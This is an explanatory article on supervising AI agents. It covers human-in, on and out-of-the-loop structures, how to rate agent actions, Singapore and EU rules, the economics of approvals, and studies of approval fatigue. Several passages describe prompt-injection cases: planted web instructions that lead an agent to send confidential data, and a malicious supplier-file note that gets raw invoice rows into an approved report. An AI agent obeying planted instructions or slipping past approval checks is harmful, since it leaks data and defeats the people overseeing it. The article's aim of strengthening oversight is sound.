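# Human-on-the-loop supervision of AI agents in teaching and work

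## The three supervision structures and where the terms come from

In human-on-the-loop supervision, an AI agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches it and can stop it, correct it or take over. This structure falls between two others. With a human in the loop, the agent proposes actions, and a person must approve each one before it takes effect. With a human out of the loop, people set the agent's limits beforehand and check its work afterwards, but nobody supervises it while it works. The ideas developed around undersea robots, missile batteries and drones, and have since spread to offices and schools.

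An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside it. For example, an agent might look up a customer's address, write a letter, send it and enter the date in the accounts, while a chatbot that only drafts the letter is not an agent in this sense. A wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody relies on it, so the reader serves as a check even if nobody planned it, but a wrong action has already happened by the time anyone reads about it.

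Someone therefore has to answer for what the agent does, and that person is its supervisor. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, declines requests and books meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she reviewed every item, she would lose most of the time the agent saves her. If she read only periodic summaries, she could miss a series of small misjudgements, each harmless alone, until they added up to something serious.

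### What happens if the person does nothing?

One way to tell in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop supervision apart is to ask what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If the agent's action doesn't take effect until she responds, she is in the loop. If it goes ahead but she could have stopped it, she is on the loop. If it goes ahead and nobody was in a position to stop it, the human is out of the loop.

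Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make the same distinction between "in" and "on" the loop. They consider a person in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution, and on the loop if the process runs to its end by default but she can prevent, change or override the result.

The test depends on what a system does, regardless of what its makers call it. Some approval screens approve automatically if nobody responds within a day, which makes them a form of on-the-loop supervision. As Baum and Laux point out, a compulsory sign-off keeps the person in the loop, however routine it has become.

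One machine can also fall under several structures at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) give the example of the Patriot air-defence system, which in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode fires unless the operator overrides it.

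In this test, "could have stopped it" has to mean in the time available. The car in Baum and Laux's example also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to interfere, and they do not count the driver as a live supervisor of that braking. Similarly, someone who watches a screen while an agent sends four hundred emails a minute is out of the loop for nearly all of them.

### One agent, supervised three ways

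Suppose a small firm has an agent that reads the ledger each morning, finds overdue invoices, and writes and emails a reminder to each customer. Some of its mistakes are easy to predict, such as sending a reminder to a customer who paid yesterday but whose payment hasn't reached the ledger, or to one who is disputing the bill with the sales team when nobody has told the accounts department.

With the bookkeeper in the loop, the morning's reminders arrive as a queue of drafts. She sees the name, the amount, the age of the debt and the text before each one goes out, and she can reword the message, hold it for a week or delete it. If she takes two weeks off, no reminders go out and the firm gets its money later. She also has to decide on every draft, even though the great majority are fine.

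When she is on the loop, the agent sends the reminders itself. The term covers both delayed and immediate sending, and what she can change depends on which is used. If each message waits in an outbox for thirty minutes, she can read it there and cancel it before the customer sees it. If messages leave at once and she watches a running list of them, she can't recall the one she is reading, but she can pause the agent before the next one, fix the fault and ring the customer to apologise. In both versions, the agent keeps sending reminders while she is on holiday, including the wrong ones.

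When she is out of the loop, she works only before and after the run. Beforehand she writes the limits: at most two reminders per invoice, no messages to customers with an open complaint, and none about sums above £5,000. Afterwards, say on Friday, she reads the log or takes an audit sample, a random selection of finished actions that she checks in full. She can then change the rules for next week, but this week's customers have already read their messages.

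| Structure | Supervisor's duty | Timing | Main skill | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve or reject each proposed action | Before it takes effect | Judging a proposal on more than the agent's own account of it | Approval turns into habit and the supervisor stops reading |
| On the loop | Watch, and step in when something goes wrong | While the agent acts | Spotting a rare fault and knowing how to take over | The supervisor misses the fault or reacts too late |
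| Out of the loop | Set limits, then check finished work | Before and after the run | Foreseeing faults and turning them into rules | A fault repeats many times before anyone looks |

### From undersea robots to office software

The term "loop" may come from control theory, according to *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on human control of autonomous systems. In control theory, a loop is the cycle in which a system measures its state, adjusts, and measures again until it reaches the state its operators want.

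Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank wrote the founding text on the person's side of that cycle at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1978. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* is about underwater machines that people operate from a distance. It describes what engineers call supervisory control, in which a computer does the moment-to-moment steering while a person gives it instructions and supervises the result.

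Sheridan and Verplank also set out a scale of ten levels of automation. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the computer decides and acts alone. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At higher levels the computer acts first and reports afterwards, or reports only on request. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the move from 5 to 6 as just another step, although it is where the computer stops needing the person's approval and the person can only stop it from acting. The objection seems right. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper's holiday stops the emails only if they need her approval.

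Sheridan later split the supervisor's job into five functions, which Baum and colleagues apply to AI agents. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer (for an agent, by writing its instructions and settings), monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome. On-the-loop supervision relies on monitoring and intervening. Baum and colleagues argue that as a process becomes more automatic, it is harder to monitor closely without losing the benefit of automating it, so planning, teaching and learning become more important.

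In its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*, the United States Air Force (2009) tied this engineering idea to the new phrase. It assumed that robust command links would make possible "supervisory control ('man on the loop')" of drones. The planners moved people from "in" to "on" the loop because they expected that by 2047 machines would complete the whole cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting in micro- or nanoseconds. Humans would be "monitoring the execution of certain decisions" and able to override the system at once. These expectations are hard to reconcile, since nobody can veto a decision that takes a microsecond. The planners also wanted commanders to set the level of autonomy by type and phase of mission, much as they set rules of engagement for troops, and that form of control still works at high speed.

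The phrases spread without becoming official terms. "In the loop" does not appear in formal British or American doctrine, according to *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a guide to military AI principles.

The three-way division reached a wide public through the campaign against autonomous weapons. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic divided robotic weapons into those that can select targets and use force only on a human command, those that can do so while supervised by an operator who can override them, and those that can do so with no human input. They still counted some weapons in the second group, called on-the-loop, as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to matter.

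Civilian policy adopted the terms a few years later and changed their meanings. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI listed human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways of achieving oversight. It defined "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and added that this is often neither possible nor desirable. Because this definition requires only the ability to intervene, a system could meet it and still act without anyone reviewing its decisions. The group's "on the loop" covers intervention during design as well as monitoring in operation, and "in command" includes the decision whether to use the system at all.

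Singapore's first model framework for AI governance (2019, second edition 2020) distinguishes between having a human in the loop, out of the loop and "over" the loop. It includes a grid of the probability and severity of harm to help organisations choose among them. The government added a framework for agents in 2026. Schools have a variant called the teacher in the loop.

Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) accuses policymakers of adopting an engineering term in order to move people further from the systems they are responsible for. The Air Force plan openly predicted this shift, but the reason it gave was that people are slow.

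### Where usage conflicts

"In the loop" is the most overused of the terms. Many writers apply it to any human involvement during a system's life. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines it as a set of oversight mechanisms that may sit in data collection, model design, training, evaluation or use. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, likewise include human feedback at various stages of development. On these definitions, a person who once labelled training pictures is in the loop, though she has no say in what the finished system does. Technology executives promise that there will always be humans in the loop, but who those humans are and where they fit is still "up for grabs", according to Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025).

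Even among people who do take part while the system runs, the amount of involvement varies enormously. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, make this exact with a device from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a program that can put questions to an outside source of answers. Here the human is the source. They distinguish three set-ups:

- The human merely monitors, and the program computes its result without her. Mathematically this is a total function, one that returns an output for every input.
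- The human acts once, at the end. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, where the program prepares a single question and the answer to it is the result.
- The human and the program interact throughout. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, where the program may put many questions and use each answer in framing the next.

A bookkeeper who can only click "send" or "reject" is in the second set-up, while one who discusses each debtor with the agent as it works is in the third. Both are in the loop under the do-nothing test, but the one who discusses the debtors has far more influence over what the message says.

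The test also doesn't measure the quality of supervision. Baum and Laux observe that someone who clicks "approve" on everything without judgement is in the loop but oversees nothing. They find the same difference between taking part and overseeing in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", wording that concerns only whether a human took part, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect the public better than someone in the loop who reviews decisions perfunctorily.

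*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) argues that many systems described as human-in-the-loop are actually AI-in-the-loop, because the human controls the process and the AI supports them. An example would be a doctor who consults a diagnostic program and then makes the decision herself. The program takes no actions that someone would need to supervise.

Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber, engineers at George Washington University, have tried to classify the variants. For their 2023 talk, they reviewed cases from missile defence, driving, email and border control until further cases added nothing new. They kept "in the loop" for systems that cannot complete the task without a human and "on the loop" for those where the human only supervises. Within "in the loop", they separated teamwork, where people and machines each do part of the task, from systems where people only give approval.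 They also added "AI under the loop", in which the AI takes the role usually held by a human supervisor. A car that brakes when its driver fails to would be an example.

*Preposition Salad* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) uses five prepositions: in, on, over, along and under. The meaning of "over" varies between documents, which makes them harder to compare. In Singapore's framework, it means a person who monitors and can take over, which is on-the-loop supervision. In Singh and Szajnfarber's scheme, it is a separate category, and Lazaros and colleagues describe the people in it as "in a position of power with respect to system goals and constraints". Baum and colleagues take that to mean control before and after the agent acts.

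Baum and Laux call setting limits in advance "anticipatory" supervision on the loop, and they also count periodic review of logs as on the loop. The bookkeeper who writes her agent's rules on Monday and reads its log on Friday is therefore on the loop for Baum and Laux but over it for Singh and Szajnfarber. She is out of the loop by the definitions in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), where an agent may receive initial guidance and then act independently. The do-nothing test also puts her out of the loop, because nobody is there to stop an email between Monday and Friday.

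## Choosing a structure for each kind of action

Few agents need the same supervision for everything they do. The invoice agent could read the ledger without supervision, send reminders while the bookkeeper monitors the outbox, and pay refunds only when she approves them. Using a single structure for the whole agent would either waste her time on the ledger or let refunds go out without her approval, so it makes more sense to choose a structure for each kind of action.

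Some coding agents, such as CodeBuddy from the Chinese technology company Tencent, come set up this way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes CodeBuddy as a case study. By default, CodeBuddy reads files without asking, but it needs an engineer's approval to edit a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or fetch something from the network. Approval to edit lasts for one session. Approval to run a command is permanent for that project or command, so the engineer is no longer in the loop when the agent runs it again. Tencent partly covers this gap with software that looks for suspicious variants of approved commands. For example, CodeBuddy can ask again if a command that used to fetch a web page now also writes an unexpected file.

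### The procedure

Whoever deploys an agent can work through four steps, and should repeat them when its tools change.

1. List the agent's actions, starting from the tools it can use. Split a kind of action wherever the stakes differ. An email to a colleague and an email to a customer belong on separate lines, and so do a £40 refund and a £40,000 one.
2. Rate each action for the probability of error, the severity of the harm, how reversible it is, how fast it takes effect and how often it happens.
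3. Assign a structure to each action, or keep the action away from the agent altogether.
4. Name the person responsible for it.

Speed matters because it determines whether a person could step in, and volume matters because it determines how many reviews they would have to do. To illustrate reversibility, IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easily rescheduled, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Some actions, such as signing a contract, are also hard to undo because they create further obligations.

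For the invoice agent, the list might look like this (the ratings are illustrative):

| Action | Probability of error | Severity | Reversibility | Speed and volume | Structure | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ledger | Low | Low | Nothing to undo | Hundreds of entries a minute | Out of the loop | Bookkeeper |
| Email a routine reminder | Moderate | Low | An apology helps | Forty each morning, after a 30-minute delay | On the loop | Bookkeeper |
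| Email a customer who disputes the bill | High | Moderate | Poor | A few a week | In the loop | Sales manager |
| Pay a refund | Low | High | Poor once the money leaves | Two a week | In the loop | Finance director |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Low | Very high | Very poor | Rare | Not available to the agent | Finance director |

An action marked "in the loop" in a table still needs a control that makes the agent stop and ask. An instruction in the agent's prompt may fail, so IMDA recommends controls the agent cannot bypass, such as blocking the payment tool until an approval arrives. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, similarly restricts its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside the limits.

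The last column should name a person. IMDA would let an organisation tie an agent to a department, but a specific person has to be able to stop the agent. PwC Singapore, the professional services firm, divides the work for an agent that drafts reports: an owner answers for whether the use is appropriate and supervised, a risk team advises, a technical team maintains the agent, and subject specialists review the text. This division is sensible, but with four parties involved, each can easily assume that another is checking. The named person also has to be reachable. If she isn't, IMDA advises refusing the action by default, so that it doesn't go ahead without her approval.

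Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, followed much the same procedure for its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, were rated low in severity and fully reversible. The agent resolves these with the employee who asked, and a reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the fault but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

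Dayos's rating of password resets looks too generous. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reverse the reset in a minute, but nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, since the impostor would simply confirm. A reversibility rating has to cover an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

Rating actions one by one also misses the risks of combining them. An agent that can both read web pages and send messages might read a page where an attacker has planted instructions and then send confidential data to a stranger, even though each action looks harmless alone. IMDA recommends mapping how untrusted data could travel through the whole system, which security engineers call taint tracing. If untrusted data could reach the step that sends messages, that step needs stricter supervision than its own rating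 would suggest. Ordinary mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next. For example, an agent that invents an inventory figure may then order far too many goods.

### Singapore's grid and its rules for agents

The four-cell grid in Singapore's 2020 framework is a simpler version of the rating step. For each decision, an organisation rates both the probability and the severity of harm to an individual as high or low. In the framework's example, an online shop recommends products automatically. A poor recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop. Organisations should also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether a human could feasibly take part, which is not possible in high-speed trading.

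The grid sorts decisions but doesn't determine the structure for each cell. If errors are unlikely and minor, the agent can probably run with nobody watching. If they are likely and severe, the agent needs approval or shouldn't have the job. Frequent small errors suit watching or sampling, because the supervisor will see enough of them to notice a pattern. Rare but severe errors are harder to handle, because people most want a human's approval there, but the reviewer sees so few errors that she may stop looking for them.

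Singapore's framework for agents came out in January 2026. The latest edition found is version 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June. IMDA still assesses risk by likelihood and severity, but separates two properties of the agent that affect them. Its action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on human involvement. An agent that searches any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change any, has a good deal of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that can browse the web and modify files, but needs approval at every step, has a large action-space and little autonomy.

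An organisation can therefore reduce the same risk by adding a reviewer or by taking away a tool. Taking away a tool the agent doesn't need is often better, because the restriction applies at all hours and takes up nobody's attention.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from most to least. At the first, the human approves every action. At the second, the human and agent work together. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the human can pause it or take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the fourth, the agent needs no approval, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

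The framework recommends checkpoints, where the agent must stop until a person approves, for high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision. It also recommends them for irreversible actions, including permanent deletion, payments and sending communications. Unusual behaviour, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median, can also trigger a checkpoint, and users may add their own, such as approval for purchases above a certain price. Taken literally, the rule for communications would hold all forty of the bookkeeper's reminders for approval, so an organisation still has to decide which of these actions are worth a review.

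### Five roles for the user

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. It illustrates all five with an agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the model, tools and request the same. When the user is an operator, she plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. When she is an observer, she gets a finished report that the agent planned, researched and wrote on its own.

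IMDA cites this scale but has only four levels. At its collaborative level, a person can take over, pause, or request changes. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the collaborator can take over, while the consultant can do no more than pause and request changes.

| Role | What the user can do | Nearest IMDA level | Structure by the do-nothing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plan the work, call on the agent, accept or refuse its suggestions | Human approves every action | In the loop |
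| Collaborator | Share the work, edit the agent's output, take over at any time | Human and agent collaborate | On the loop, with some approvals |
| Consultant | Give feedback, pause the agent and ask for changes, but not take over | No separate level | On the loop between consultations |
| Approver | Sign off consequential actions and help when the agent gets stuck | Human approves critical steps | In the loop for those actions only |
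| Observer | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch | Human observes | On the loop if somebody watches and can stop it in time, otherwise out |

An approver deals only with exceptions and has less to do with the agent than a consultant does, so "approver" is not another word for a person in the loop. The roles are most useful for checking what controls a product offers. For example, if a supplier describes its customers as collaborators, the supervisor should be able to find the button that lets her take over.

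Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can still ask before each step, and a weak one can run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. A better model may therefore still need supervision, because even if it makes fewer errors, a wrong payment costs as much as before.

They also propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. Changing the tools or the environment could invalidate the certificate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to help sort a company's agents into risk tiers. Both schemes rate the agent as a whole, which suits a register of agents but is too coarse for a supervisor. The approver level comes closest to what a supervisor needs, because it lets the user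 specify in advance which actions require her approval.

### What a review is worth

A rough calculation can help to decide which actions deserve individual approval. Approval pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is a harmful error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss if it goes through, and c is the cost of one review. The left-hand side is the loss that a review prevents on average.

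Suppose that 1% of the agent's actions are harmful errors, the bookkeeper catches 60% of them, and each review takes £1 of her time. If an error costs £50, a review saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × £50 = £0.30, so she shouldn't approve these actions one at a time. If an error costs £5,000, a review saves an average of £30 and is well worth her time. Reviews break even when an error costs about £167.

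The result depends heavily on d, which is often low because people who approve long queues of correct actions stop reading them. If the bookkeeper catches only 10% of errors, the break-even loss rises to £1,000. If she clicks "approve" on everything, she saves nothing. Feng and colleagues similarly say that an agent that could earn money by itself and one that needs a simple approval first pose similar risks in practice. The cost c should include her wages, the delay, and any good actions she rejects by mistake.

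Watching has its own d and c. Say that it costs £0.10 an action, because she only glances at each one, and that she stops 30% of harmful errors in time. With p still at 1%, the average gain or loss per action is then:

| Loss from an error | Approving each action | Watching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | −£0.88 | −£0.04 | Neither |
| £50 | −£0.70 | +£0.05 | Watching |
| £200 | +£0.20 | +£0.50 | Watching |
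| £5,000 | +£29.00 | +£14.90 | Approving |

When an error would lose £200, approval passes the test, but watching does better. On these figures, watching becomes worth its cost at a loss of about £33, and approval does better than watching above £300. However, an error counts as caught only if the watcher can still prevent the harm. If a payment leaves at once and can't be recovered, her d is close to zero, and watching is poor value even though it is cheap.

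### Where the calculation breaks down

Often nobody knows p. If a reviewer checks 300 independent actions and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%. That may be enough for the reminders. But for the £5,000 payments, a review at d = 0.6 is worth its cost if p is above roughly 0.03%, and it would take about 9,000 error-free payments to show that p is lower. Few small firms will ever make that many, and a new version of the model could make the old record irrelevant. Organisations relax supervision as a record builds up, but for rare, expensive actions they may wait a long time for enough evidence.

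The formula also treats each error as a separate event, whereas software tends to repeat its mistakes. If there is a 1% chance that a fault spoils all of the next 1,000 reminders, at £50 each, the expected loss per message is the same as before, so reviewing every message still costs more than it saves. But the bookkeeper could read the first three for £3. If she had a 60% chance of spotting the fault each time, and the three chances were independent, she would catch it 94% of the time and save about £468 on average. Repeat checks by the same tired person aren't really independent, but even one check at the start of the batch is well worth £1.

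Averages are a poor guide to losses that an organisation couldn't survive. If an error has a one in 100,000 chance of costing £100,000, a review with d = 0.6 saves £0.60 on average, so it fails the test if it costs £1. A large bank can follow the test, but a firm with £80,000 in its account should probably pay the extra £0.40.

Other harms, such as an injury or a false accusation of cheating against a student, have no sensible price. Anyone who assigns one can adjust it to get the answer they want. The calculation also ignores who bears the loss. The organisation pays c, while L may fall on a customer or an applicant who never agreed to take that risk to save the organisation money.

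Finally, some people have a right to a human decision regardless of the expense. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene.

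### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. In education, the category covers systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. In employment, it covers systems that target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers systems that inform decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor performance. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, along with certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A separate rule covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

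Some systems on the list are not high-risk because they pose no significant risk, for example if they only perform a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. An agent that books meeting rooms isn't high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it also ranks job applicants. The Act bans some other uses even with human supervision, such as inferring the emotions of staff or students, except for medical or safety reasons.

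Article 14 requires effective oversight mainly through the system's design, so the duty falls on the provider, which develops the system. Depending on the circumstances, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong), override or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The Article requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in policing and border control. For other high-risk uses, on-the-loop supervision can be enough if the supervisor can actually intervene.

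Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who isn't allowed to overrule the software doesn't qualify. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. The Act also applies to organisations outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, as the scope provisions in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) show.

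The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, it delayed the duties by 16 months for those uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had wanted to link the start to how ready the supporting measures were, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the final text has fixed delays instead. The postponement doesn't affect Article 22 of the data protection law, so an employer whose agent rejects applicants with no human involved already needs a legal basis for doing so.

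## Approving actions one at a time

Once an organisation decides which actions need approval, it has to set up the approval step. In the invoice example, the finance director approves refunds. Suppose the agent wants to refund £40 to a customer who paid a bill twice.

1. The agent reaches a checkpoint, because the payment tool won't run without an approval.
2. The agent stops, and the software saves its place in the task.
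3. The finance director receives a request showing the action, the amount, the customer and the evidence, such as two matching payments on the bank statement.
4. She approves the refund, edits it or refuses it.
5. The software logs the request, what she saw, what she decided and how long she took. The agent then resumes with her answer.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes running these steps as a separate service for all of an organisation's agents. The service would determine when to ask, whom to ask, what kind of answer to seek and which channel to use, so an urgent request might arrive as a text message and a routine one by email. Cheng and Cheng haven't tested the design on users, but a shared service would at least give the organisation one set of rules and one log.

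The approval has to apply to the exact action the finance director saw. If the agent can change the details afterwards, it might pay £400 when she approved £40. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends checking again whenever the details change after the review.

### Plans, actions and finished products

A supervisor can approve the agent's plan before work starts, each action as it comes up, or the finished product. Approving a plan takes one decision per task and can catch a misunderstood goal or a missing step, but not mistakes the agent makes while carrying out a good plan.

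*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of checking on 248 people, who used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan, correct each action, do both or do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws. Among the people who couldn't edit the flawed plans, 79% to 97% trusted them, depending on the task and the group.

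Editing often made plans worse. On the three tasks with correct plans, average quality fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 when people could edit them. Editing helped on a currency task where the agent had put two trades into one step. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, while 10–13% of those who could edit it did.

Even with a top-quality plan, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because it entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. In the task of planning a trip to Japan, for example, it often chose an itinerary that broke the instructions. About 23% of the people who could correct each action ended up with the right trip, compared with 3–6% of those who couldn't. Checking actions helped more consistently than editing plans, but neither made a reliable difference across all six tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old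 model, so current agents should make fewer mistakes.

Approving actions one at a time can catch a wrong amount or recipient, but it can miss an error spread over several steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and tool are approved and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

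Someone who approves the finished product can compare it with the original request and notice that, say, a supplier is missing from the accounts, but she can't undo what the agent did along the way. This kind of approval suits work that stays private until she signs it off, such as a draft report or code changes that engineers review before release.

### What the supervisor needs

She has to know the subject well enough to disagree with the agent. Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced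 readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Few real products would go from a perfect start to a 30% error rate, so the drop may be smaller in practice.

Other studies have found less bias among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with practising doctors, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show how they handled assessments that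 were wrong.

The supervisor also needs evidence that doesn't come only from the agent. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Such a prompt can be close to useless because, if the command runs a script, approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much better evidence helps people who review an agent's requests. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The fuller versions drew on a record of what the agent had done, kept by separate software that did not rely on the agent's own account.

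| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked to show the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from linking the facts is uncertain, because only 20 people used each version. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe. In ordinary work, a reviewer may see hundreds of safe requests before an unsafe one.

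Reading the evidence takes time, and refusing has to be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. At work, a refusal may mean writing an explanation, delaying a colleague and missing a target. The supervisor needs the authority to refuse anyway, and her employer shouldn't count refusals against her.

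### How approval decays with volume

Ten agents that each take 30 actions an hour take 300 in total. If a quarter of these need approval, their supervisor gets 75 requests an hour, or one every 48 seconds. At the median pace in Hossain and colleagues' study, she would spend about 42 minutes of every hour on requests with linked evidence. She would make 600 decisions in an eight-hour day, whereas the study's volunteers made 12 in a session of about 20 minutes.

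People who answer this many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove anyone is careless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The supervisor of the ten agents would reach her fiftieth prompt in 40 minutes.

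The company published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to protect, so an engineer might be more careful with her company's database. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. However, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

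Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much better results over a short session. In one group, 34 people without a software background approved or refused each of an agent's 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time. Participants may have welcomed some of those they let through, since 30 of the 34 allowed the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight.

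These catch rates greatly affect what a review is worth. The bookkeeper's £1 reviews broke even at a loss of about £167 because she caught 60% of errors. If she caught 13.6%, the break-even loss would be about £735, and at 5% it would be £2,000.

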